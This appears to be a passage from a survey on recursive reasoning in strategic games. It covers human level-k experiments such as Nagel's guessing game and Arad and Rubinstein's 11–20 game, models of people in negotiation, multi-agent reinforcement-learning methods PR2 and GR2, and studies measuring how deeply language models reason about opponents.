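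Guesses fell quickly over the four rounds, with the median in one session going from 35 to 17, 9 and 3, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed the same. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, step 2 was still the most common in every round, and only the starting point fell. Nagel found that a simpler rule explained 73% of the changes: players who had aimed too high relative to the previous average aimed lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher.

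In their 1994 experiment, Stahl and Wilson used payoff tables with three actions per player. According to Nagel, they found that people reasoned one or two steps deep or played the equilibrium strategy. Each person played many games, so a researcher can look for the rule that best fits all of that person's choices.

Camerer and colleagues reported that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. Nagel's first-round averages show how far a designer could rely on that figure. The table compares the actual target in each version with the one that a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 predicts, and gives the τ that would reproduce the average guess:

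| Target | Players | Average guess | Actual target | Predicted target (τ = 1.5) | Best-fitting τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 48 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.3 | 1.1 |
| Four thirds | 51 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 94.3 | 0.7 |

The forecast is excellent in the first version, good in the second and poor in the third, although the players came from the same kind of group and the rules differed by only one number.

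### A game built to bring out the levels

A guessing game requires some arithmetic, and a player may have heard of the equilibrium. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) uses a game that avoids both problems. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more shekels.

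The natural starting point is 20, the largest sure amount. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. A player can take the next step without being certain of what others will choose. For example, a player who expects everyone to ask for 19 or 20 should ask for 18 if more than 52.5% will choose 19.

In equilibrium, players randomise so that every request they use earns 20 on average. For example, asking for 19 earns 20 on average only if 5% of players ask for 20, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20.

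Arad and Rubinstein gave this game to 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. They also tried two variants. In the "cycle" version, with 72 students, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 a more attractive choice. In the "costless" version, with 53 students, a player gets 20 for choosing 20 and 17 for choosing any other number, plus the same bonus for being one below the other player. Going from 19 to 18 or 17 therefore costs nothing. These are the percentages choosing each number:

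| Number | Level | Equilibrium (basic and cycle) | Basic | Cycle | Costless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 11–15 | 5–9 | 25 | 14 | 3 | 12 |

In the basic version, 74% of the students chose 19, 18 or 17, which correspond to levels 1, 2 and 3. Afterwards the students explained their choices in writing. Almost all who had chosen 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, as did 77% of those who had chosen 17. Only one student described four steps of reasoning, and those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed.

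People went no deeper when each extra step was free, so the cost of giving up sure shekels doesn't explain why they stopped. A vague starting point doesn't explain it either. Making 20 a more attractive starting point raised the share at level 1 from 12% to 47% and cut the share at level 3 from 32% to 10%. Students who could evidently have taken three steps took fewer when they expected more people to ask for 20.

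Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop because they don't believe others will take more than two steps. They suggest that this may reflect a habit of language, since most people lose track of a sentence with four layers of what one person thinks another is thinking. But they point out that a player can work out what level 0 does, then level 1, then level 2, remembering only the latest answer, without holding such a sentence in mind. RMM solves its structures in the same order.

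### Does competition make people think further ahead?

Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang studied recursive reasoning in 2002 with a game in which players take turns. There are four cells, A to D, and each gives both players a payoff. Play starts at A, where the first player can stop or move to B. The second player can then stop or move to C, and the first player can stop there or move to D. Here is an example in which the two payoffs always add up to 5:

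| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Second player | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

At C, the first player would move on to D. A second player who looks only one cell ahead sees 4 at C and moves there from B, so the first player ends up with 4. A second player who foresees the move to D stops at B, which leaves the first player with 2. The first player should therefore leave A only if the second player is short-sighted. Staying at A shows that the first player expects the second to predict the first player's choice at C.

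Hedden and Zhang found that college students at first tended to treat the opponent as short-sighted and were slow to change their minds. Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young (2012), in *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games*, repeated the test in four experiments with games in which one player's gain was the other's loss, as in the table. Their students assumed from the start that the opponent would look ahead. They often assumed this even when the opponent was short-sighted, a mistake that would earn them 3 instead of 4 in the example.

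Making the payoffs add up to a constant makes the game more competitive. It also makes the game easier, because a player needs to remember only one number per cell. Either change could explain the deeper reasoning. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, by Qu, Doshi and Goodie, itself describes the competitive games as representationally simpler.

In 2010, Doshi, Qu, Goodie and Young fitted I-POMDPs to choices in both kinds of game. A standard I-POMDP agent would have matched students poorly, because it updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and always takes its best action. They therefore let the modelled player underweight new evidence and make mistakes according to a softmax rule. With these changes, the model predicted choices accurately enough for them to call I-POMDPs a viable way to model people. The students' slow learning is a reason for an agent to assume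 that people will also underweight new evidence when they revise their opinion of it.

People don't necessarily reason recursively in competitive games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* compared the choices of children and adults with those of simulated players who reasoned to different depths. Many people appeared to use theory of mind, but the method often classified them as following a simpler rule based only on the previous round.

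### One choice, several explanations

Suppose someone guesses 22 when the target is two thirds of the average. Under the level-k model, that person is at level 2. Under the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, the closest match is level 5 or higher. The person might also be able to reason through fifty steps but expect everyone else to pick 33, or might have seen an earlier group average 33. These people would all guess 22 but would react differently if told they were playing against game theorists.

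Researchers have usually attributed such play to limited reasoning ability. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) proposes a way to test that assumption without separate measures of ability or sophistication, because those measures may capture something else. Results from the cycle version of the 11–20 game already show that beliefs about others explain part of such play.

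Time pressure also makes it harder to infer levels from choices. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found little learning when people repeated the game, but choices closer to equilibrium when they had to hurry. They suggest that people in a hurry choose intuitively and are less drawn to the higher amounts. Since the equilibrium puts half its weight on 15 and 16, a researcher who read levels directly from the numbers could conclude that people reason more deeply under time pressure.

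The estimated level also depends on what the researcher assumes about level 0. In a hide-and-seek game, one player hides a prize behind one of several labelled options, such as A, B, A, A, and the other looks for it. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained the choices with a level-k model in which level 0 favours the options that stand out, and their best fit included many players at levels 3 and 4. Arad and Rubinstein report that Stefan Penczynski studied the arguments players gave and found no common starting point and few people who went beyond two steps. Wolff (2017) measured in four experiments which options people actually noticed. When level 0 was based on these measurements, the model no longer explained the choices. Letting players in the model pick the more noticeable option when payoffs were equal made it explain the choices in hide-and-seek again, but not in a game where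 both players try to choose different options.

An agent that estimates a person's depth of reasoning in one game may not be able to use that estimate in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber, in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found that people's levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games. In another family, levels had virtually no correlation from game to game, and even the ranking of players changed. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally didn't predict people's levels either.

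### Learning models of people from negotiation

Sevan Ficici and Avi Pfeffer studied how much recursive structure helps a computer agent that deals with people. In their game, each player has coloured chips and a piece on a board of coloured squares. A player gives up a chip of a square's colour to move there. Each player earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 25 for each square short of it, and earns 10 for each unused chip. Two proposers each offer a trade to a responder, who can accept at most one. The proposers see the responder's chips but not each other's.

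A trade can help both sides. Suppose a proposer with four chips is one square from the goal but lacks a chip of the right colour, and so scores 40 − 25 = 15. The responder has the missing chip but is two squares away and can't move, and so scores −10. If they swap one chip each, the proposer reaches the goal with three chips left and scores 130. The responder can move one square closer and scores 5.

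Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, recorded 268 games among 69 people and fitted several models of a proposer to them. All the models use softmax choice and give weight to the other side's gain as well as the proposer's own. The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each gave to the offer a person actually made, in 108 choices held back from the fitting:

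| Model of the proposer | Probability of the actual offer |
|---|---|
| Picks at random | 2.4% |
| Doesn't reason about the other players | 5.0% |
| Reasons about the responder | 5.8% |
| Also reasons about the rival proposer | 6.4% |
| Also reasons about the rival's model of itself | 6.4% |

Each of the first two steps of reasoning improved the forecast significantly, but the last did not improve it. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the deepest model, because fitting it would have taken too much computation, so Ficici and Pfeffer borrowed its weights from a simpler model. However, the second-deepest model also used borrowed weights, and further fitting couldn't improve them.

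They then let computer agents make offers to 59 new people. Some agents imitated people by making the offer that a model considered most likely. Others used a model to predict the rival's offer and made the best purely selfish response. In 45 starting positions that Ficici and Pfeffer chose to bring out the differences, the results were:

| Proposer | Offers accepted | Proposer's total gain | Responder's total gain |
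|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Imitator that ignores other players | 7.4 | 574 | 163 |
| Imitator that models both other players | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best selfish agent | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

The selfish agent expected people to accept aggressive offers, which they often refused. The best imitator used the same model of the responder but did better, because its learned preference for generous offers kept it away from the offers where the model was most wrong. An RMM agent resembles the selfish agent because it searches for the action with the highest predicted payoff, even if that prediction is high only because of an error in its model.

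People's generosity is also hard to interpret. A proposer may offer a lot out of kindness, or because they think the responder will refuse anything less. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, proved that a model can separate the two motives if the offers vary enough. An offer's expected value to the proposer is the proposer's own valuation multiplied by their estimate of the chance that it will be accepted. When an offer is so attractive that acceptance is practically certain, its expected value is almost the same as the valuation, so these offers reveal the proposer's preferences. Once those are known, less attractive offers reveal the proposer's beliefs.

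Across 536 proposals, the model fitted best when it allowed proposers to have wrong beliefs about responders, but the improvement over assuming correct beliefs was tiny and only suggestive (p = 0.07). About two thirds of responders cared mainly about their own gain. One group of proposers appeared to think the share was half, and the other appeared to think it was 97%.

A model in which proposers expect responders to share their preferences fit worse than a model without beliefs. Designers of recursive models could make the same mistake by copying the agent's own payoffs into its model of a person, which is an easy way to fill in a missing matrix.

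### Comparing the models' predictions

A model with many parameters can fit existing data well but predict new data badly. James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, therefore fitted five kinds of model to part of the data from ten earlier sets of experiments and tested them on the rest. The most accurate model combined levels of reasoning with softmax mistakes, as Stahl and Wilson had proposed in 1994. It predicted better than level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and quantal response equilibrium.

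The model's fitted parameters, however, were implausible as descriptions of how people think. Wright and Leyton-Brown used this finding to develop a simpler family of models that predicted even better. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's levels correspond to steps in people's reasoning.

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted people's behaviour better than the leading theories did. Zhu and colleagues then built an interpretable version of the network and found that both the accuracy of people's responses and their capacity to reason about others depended on the game's complexity. This would help explain why a person's level changes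 between games, and why one value of τ doesn't suit all of them.

### What an agent should assume about people

Experiments support modelling strangers in an unfamiliar game as a mixture of levels 0 to 3 with softmax mistakes. To model and respond to all of these levels, an agent needs at most four layers of payoff matrices in RMM, or strategy level 3 in an I-POMDP. Deeper nesting would add computation to model higher-level players, whom experimenters have rarely found.

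The proportion of people at each level matters more than the maximum depth. Against the students in the basic 11–20 game, asking for 17 was worth the most, an average of 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels. In the cycle version, which changes the rules only slightly, asking for 18 was worth 27.4 and asking for 17 only 21.4. An agent that still asked for 17 would have earned 6 shekels less on average than one that asked for 18, though more than the equilibrium strategy, which was worth about 20 in both games.

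A designer should therefore estimate the proportion of people at each level, the size of their mistakes and the behaviour of level 0 from games as close as possible to the one the agent will play. Without such data, the average of 1.5 steps is a reasonable start. The designer should also estimate people's preferences, since a responder who resents a greedy offer will refuse it at any level of reasoning. If people have had a lot of practice at similar games, equilibrium becomes a better forecast. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* notes that learning tends to lead to equilibrium.

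Once play begins, the agent can update its estimate for the person it faces, but it should be slow to apply that estimate to a different kind of game. Where a wrong forecast would have serious consequences, Ficici and Pfeffer's results suggest starting with what people in the same position usually do, and moving towards the calculated best response only as the model proves accurate for that person.

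## Do learned agents and language models reason recursively?

The methods above mostly start from models that a designer wrote down, even if the agent revises them later, whereas a learned agent gets its behaviour from training. A language model learns largely from text, which includes decades of writing about guessing games. Researchers have built recursion into both learned agents and language models, and have tried to measure how much recursion language models use without being prompted to.

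### Learning how others will respond

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that have earned more reward. Many such agents learn a *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward of each action a in each state s. When other agents are present, the estimate Q(s, a, b) also depends on their actions b, so the agent must predict b, as R1 does.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called PR2, in which the forecast depends on the agent's own action:

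joint behaviour = π(a | s) × ρ(b | s, a)

Here π is the agent's policy and ρ is its model of how the others respond when it takes action a. The agent learns π, ρ and Q together from a record of past play. The recursion is only a single loop, in which the agent predicts how the others will respond to its action and uses that prediction to choose. Wen and colleagues stopped there because people seem to reason only one or two levels deep.

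In RMM, R1 makes one forecast of R2's action and uses it to evaluate all its own actions, because the robots choose at the same time. A PR2 agent makes a separate forecast for each of its own actions. Separate forecasts are reasonable over a long training run, because the other agents adapt to what the agent tends to do, but in a single simultaneous choice R2 can't respond to a move it hasn't seen.

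The best-fitting ρ gives each response b a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a, b)), where Q is the agent's own Q-function, so the agent predicts that the others will tend to do what is good for the agent. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which adapts PR2 for its experiments, notes that such a model need not match the opponents' real behaviour.

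In the robot game, this formula makes R1 expect R2 to go to P2 with probability 0.96 if R1 goes to P1, and to go to P1 with probability 0.79 if R1 goes to P2. R1 then values going to P1 at 4.86, going to P2 at 3.57 and staying put at 3.70, so it would go to P1 however thick the trees were. If R2 has only a 0.1 chance of seeing P2, going to P1 is actually worth 1.4 and going to P2 is worth 2. The formula suits a team with a shared reward, but in a competitive game it predicts that opponents will help.

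A PR2 agent also differs from an I-POMDP agent in that it holds no beliefs about another agent's beliefs and adds no models to the state. Training replaces the search through nested decision problems, so the method can handle much larger problems, but it can't represent a fact such as "R2 probably can't see P2".

PR2 did well where agents had to coordinate. In one test, two agents chose numbers between −10 and 10 and shared a reward that had a low peak of 0 and a high peak of 10. They started on the slope of the low peak. PR2 agents found the high peak, while only one rival algorithm ever did, and rarely. In competitive tasks, PR2 beat every rival except MADDPG, whose agents have access to the other agents' policies during training. PR2 did especially badly in a task that required deceiving an adversary, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the adversary had already learned the deceptive strategy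 in training.

### Adding more levels

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) extends the method to any number of levels, under the name GR2. Level 0 acts at random. In one version each higher level responds to the level just below, as in level-k theory, and in the other it responds to a Poisson mixture of all lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

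To keep the computation manageable, the agent uses a single predicted action at each lower level instead of a distribution. It also uses one set of network parameters for all its own levels and another for all the opponents' levels. An agent that reasons through more levels therefore applies the same learned functions more times.

These are the guesses that groups of ten identical agents settled on after training in the game of guessing a multiple p of the average:

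| Game | Equilibrium | GR2, level 3 | GR2, level 2 | GR2, level 1 | PR2 | No model of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 30.2 |
| p = 1.1 | 100 | 99.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 64.0 | 52.2 |

Recursion depth explains less of this than it seems to. GR2 at level 1 and PR2 both use one level of recursion, yet they differ from each other far more than GR2 at level 1 differs from GR2 at level 3, so other details of the algorithms must account for most of the gap between GR2 and PR2. The levels also mean something different for these agents than for people. A level-1 person would guess 35 when p is 0.7, but a level-1 GR2 agent ends near 0 because it plays the game many times and keeps adjusting.

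Later work moved towards learning compact representations of nested beliefs. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described PR2 as the state of the art for learned belief models and dismissed I-POMDPs as limited to small problems. NestRL (2026), which has a separate policy for each level, continued this line of work.

### Prompting a language model to take the other side

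A language model can play a game from a written description of the rules, without any training on that game. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to build recursion out of ordinary prompts. To choose a move at depth K, the program prompts the model, in a fresh session for each opponent, to predict that opponent's move at depth K − 1. Each prediction depends on further sessions that predict everyone else's moves at depth K − 2, and so on down to depth 1, where the model answers directly from the rules and the player's past moves. A final session then uses the predicted moves to choose the action.

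The computation grows in the same way as RMM's. With five players, one decision takes 5 calls to the model at K = 2 and 21 at K = 3.

In a game where players try to guess 0.8 of the average guess, GPT-4 using this method at K = 2 won 65% of rounds, averaged over several kinds of opponent. It won 40% when a single prompt told it to predict the others' choices before making its own, and 16% when it answered directly. Some of the advantage may come from using a separate session for each opponent, which would keep the model's own plans out of its forecasts, rather than from the nesting.

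Going from K = 2 to K = 3 did not always help. It lowered the win rate from 82% to 77% against opponents that answered directly, but raised it from 52% to 60% against opponents at K = 2. Each figure comes from about 100 rounds, so either change could be due to chance. In an auction game where players bid for water to survive a drought, the extra level added 1.5 rounds of survival against K = 2 opponents but none against direct ones. These results fit those from Vidal and Durfee's library market, where extra depth helped only if the model of the other side was right.

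### Keeping several hypotheses

*Hypothetical Minds*, an agent that Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built on GPT-4, comes closer to RMM's alternative models. The agent writes hypotheses about each other player in plain language, such as "this player always collects rock". It predicts the player's next move from each hypothesis and scores the hypothesis by the result:

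new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

A hypothesis's score moves 30% of the way toward 1 after a correct prediction and 30% of the way toward −1 after a wrong one. Once a score passes 0.7, the agent plans using that hypothesis. A hypothesis that starts at 0 passes 0.7 after four correct predictions in a row (0.3, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76), and a single miss then drops it to 0.23. The agent also asks the language model for new hypotheses, showing it the best ones so far. This lets the agent extend its list, which RMM's use of Bayes's rule can't do.

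Hypothetical Minds acts on one hypothesis at a time, whereas RMM averages over all of them. Suppose R1 thinks there is a 0.4 chance that R2 can see P2. The most likely hypothesis is then that R2 can't. If R1 plans on that hypothesis, it goes to P2 for a payoff of 2. If it averaged over both hypotheses, it would go to P1 for an expected payoff of 2.6.

The learned methods fill the slots in RMM's structure as follows:

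| RMM component | PR2 and GR2 | K-Level Reasoning | Hypothetical Minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | Learned from rewards | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and past rewards |
| Others' payoffs | The agent's own Q-function | Rules in the prompt | Only what a hypothesis mentions |
| Alternative models | None, apart from GR2's mixture of levels | One model per opponent | Several hypotheses per opponent |
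| Modelling probabilities | Fixed Poisson weights in one version of GR2 | None | Scores that select one hypothesis |
| Bottom level | A learned response in PR2, random choice in GR2 | The language model's direct answer | The hypothesis itself |

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four simulated worlds from the Melting Pot benchmark, against 30 sets of partners and opponents. It beat the reinforcement-learning agents in three of the worlds, even though they had trained for at least a billion steps. In the fourth, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it did worse than OPRE, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns broad responses to other players' behaviour. Cross and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's poor spatial reasoning, which led the agent to travel far for items it could have found nearby. In a competitive game, the agent earned lower rewards when it did not score its hypotheses.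 These results support keeping and testing alternative models more than nesting them, because the agent doesn't have to represent what the other player thinks of it.

### How deep do language models go?

The simplest measure converts an average first guess, g, into a number of steps, k. If the target is 0.8 of the average, k is the depth for which 50 × 0.8ᵏ = g. By this measure, Zhang and colleagues found a depth of 0.25 for GPT-4 when it answered directly, 1.18 with their method at K = 2 and 1.89 at K = 3. Laboratory participants scored 0.87, newspaper readers 1.91 and game theorists 2.63, but in a game with a target of two thirds.

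Telling GPT-4 only to think step by step gave a depth of 1.25, slightly more than the recursive method at K = 2. So in 2024, GPT-4 could reach this depth, but it did so only when the prompt made it reason.

Models built to reason before answering go deeper by default. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) estimated depth in three classic games and found that reasoning models reached about three levels in two-person guessing games, compared with fewer than two for people. According to Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models guessed about 18 in beauty contests where people guessed about 37. If the target was two thirds of the average, those guesses correspond to 2.5 steps for models and 0.7 for people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that such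 differences between people and models persist across model generations and prompting strategies.

These numbers are weaker evidence of reasoning than the same numbers for people, because the guessing game and its solution appear all over the internet and a model may recall the answer without working it out. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a model that could recognise familiar games on randomly generated payoff matrices without names or stories. The model had to find an equilibrium of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It succeeded 34% of the time with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. This task is harder than taking one or two steps of reasoning, so a low score doesn't rule out some recursive reasoning.

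The games used in these tests can also be flawed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a game called "11–20 Money Request", but its rules differ from Arad and Rubinstein's. As the paper describes it, the lower request wins whenever the two add up to more than 20, which any two requests between 11 and 20 do. The paper gives 15 each as the equilibrium, although a player could then gain by asking for 14. Scores from this game can't be compared with the levels that Arad and Rubinstein measured in students.

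### A test with one right answer for every level

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games to avoid both problems. In their games, each level of reasoning up to a chosen depth must lead to a different action. The bridge game does not meet this requirement, because players at levels 2 and 4 both take the bridge. Neither does the simplest form of the negotiation game that Zhang and colleagues had used, in which a level-2 player makes the same demand as a level-0 player.

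In one of their new games, five players sit in a ring and each asks for a number from 1 to 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. If level 0 chooses 20, levels 1 to 9 choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model that only subtracts 3 each time makes its first mistake at level 4. The other games are a modified 11–20 game, an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and a game in which two players demand shares of 20.

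Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B at target depths from 1 to 10. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's level of reasoning. In the other the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the rest. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right action, from the worst model to the best, using the most informative records of past moves:

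| Game | Told the opponent's level | Given past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game in the first column, but it was almost always within one level of the target. Beyond level 4 it took correct steps but stopped one step early, which looks more like a miscount than a limit on depth. The other three models scored between 71% and 93% when told the level. These models can carry out much longer chains than people, who rarely go beyond three levels unprompted, at least when the prompt specifies the length.

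The collapse in the demand game is less informative than it looks. Each player gets its demand if the two demands add up to 20 or less. Otherwise the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. Against a level-5 opponent, which most often asks for 15, Zhang and Sarkar count 14 as the right answer. But they generated the past moves with a softmax rule, so even under their most precise setting the opponent asks for 15 only about 49% of the time, for 14 about 25% of the time, and for less otherwise. Against that mixture, asking for 14 earns about 5.5 on average and asking for 12 earns about 8.4, so an agent that maximised expected utility, as RMM does, would be marked wrong. Accepting answers that were one level off hardly raised the scores in this game, as one would expect if the models were allowing for the opponent's variation.

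In the condition with past moves, the models that wrote something like "the opponent expects me to choose X" were more accurate in the trials where they wrote it. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% in trials with such a statement and 19% in the rest, and DeepSeek's was 21% and 10%. The models chose when to reason this way, so they may have done so more often in easier trials, which could explain the difference.

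### What models do over many rounds

When players meet repeatedly, a model can predict others from their past moves without modelling what they think. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 exploitable programs. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against programs that followed fixed patterns, and found the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

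Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's choices. The programs for both people and models tracked what the opponent tended to do but not the opponent's view of the player, so the people and models were all level-1 players. The program for people recorded how often the opponent played each move, the Gemini programs recorded this separately for each previous move, and GPT 5.1's program used an even larger table. These programs fit the choices, but the models may compute their choices differently.

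The stronger models therefore did better in this game because they had better statistics at the same nesting depth. In RMM's terms, their sub-intentional models were richer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to separate the two kinds of prediction. Fifty copies of GPT-5 each decided whether to join a public project. An agent that joined received its private value, between 0 and 49, plus β for every participant, minus a cost announced that round. In equilibrium, an agent joins if its value is at least (cost − 50β) / (1 − β). With β at 0.25 and a cost of 25, the threshold is 16.7, regardless of the costs in earlier rounds.

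When costs rose steadily, seeing three past rounds cut the typical error in the number of participants from 6.2 to 0.8 at β = 0.25. When costs alternately rose and fell by shrinking amounts and β was 0.75, the error with three past rounds was 14.2, about the same as GPT-5's error on single, unconnected rounds. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were extending trends rather than reasoning about one another.

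Their own results are more mixed than this. In the sequence they label "diverging", which neither rose nor fell steadily, history cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3 at β = 0.25, and reduced it to 8.8 at β = 0.75. The equilibrium is also a questionable standard for good reasoning here. If the other 49 agents don't play it, an agent that ignores what they have been doing will misjudge how many will join.

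Teo found less adaptation in Qwen 2.5, a family of older open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions contributed differently from smaller ones in a repeated public goods game, but their contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, while people's usually decline. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in the last round, although the prompt pointed it out. Teo takes this as a sign that they retrieve a typical level of play for a type of game. The result may not extend to stronger models, since Teo reports that 25 models tested in a benchmark did defect in the last round.

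### Does explicit nesting add anything?

Much of the evidence in favour of explicit recursion comes from weaker systems. On SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations, K-Level Reasoning raised the overall score of Llama 3.1 70B from 2.98 to 3.52, while GPT-4o went from 3.51 to 3.59, which was not a significant improvement. One would expect this if the stronger model already did most of what the extra prompts supplied. The rock-paper-scissors results are consistent with this, since the best players used no second level.

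But that game was a poor test of the benefits of nesting, because most of the programs Wang and colleagues analysed in detail had fixed habits and did not model the player. The others were adaptive and did model the player. Such a program might predict rock from the player's past moves and play paper, and a player who worked out that prediction could win with scissors. Both people and language models did worse against the adaptive programs than against the simpler ones, so a player who reasoned one level deeper could have won more. A purely statistical learner could also find this strategy by learning how the program's moves depend on the learner's own moves.

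The case for explicit models is strongest when a partner's knowledge or goals have just changed. In the earlier example, a recursive model could adjust its prediction as soon as R2 lost interest in P2, but a prediction based only on R2's past moves could not. A language model might draw the right conclusion if told about the change, and Zhang and Sarkar's results suggest that current models can follow a long chain of such conclusions when the prompt gives the starting point. None of these studies changed what a frontier model's partner knew or wanted in the middle of a game and compared the model's play with and without an explicit nested model.
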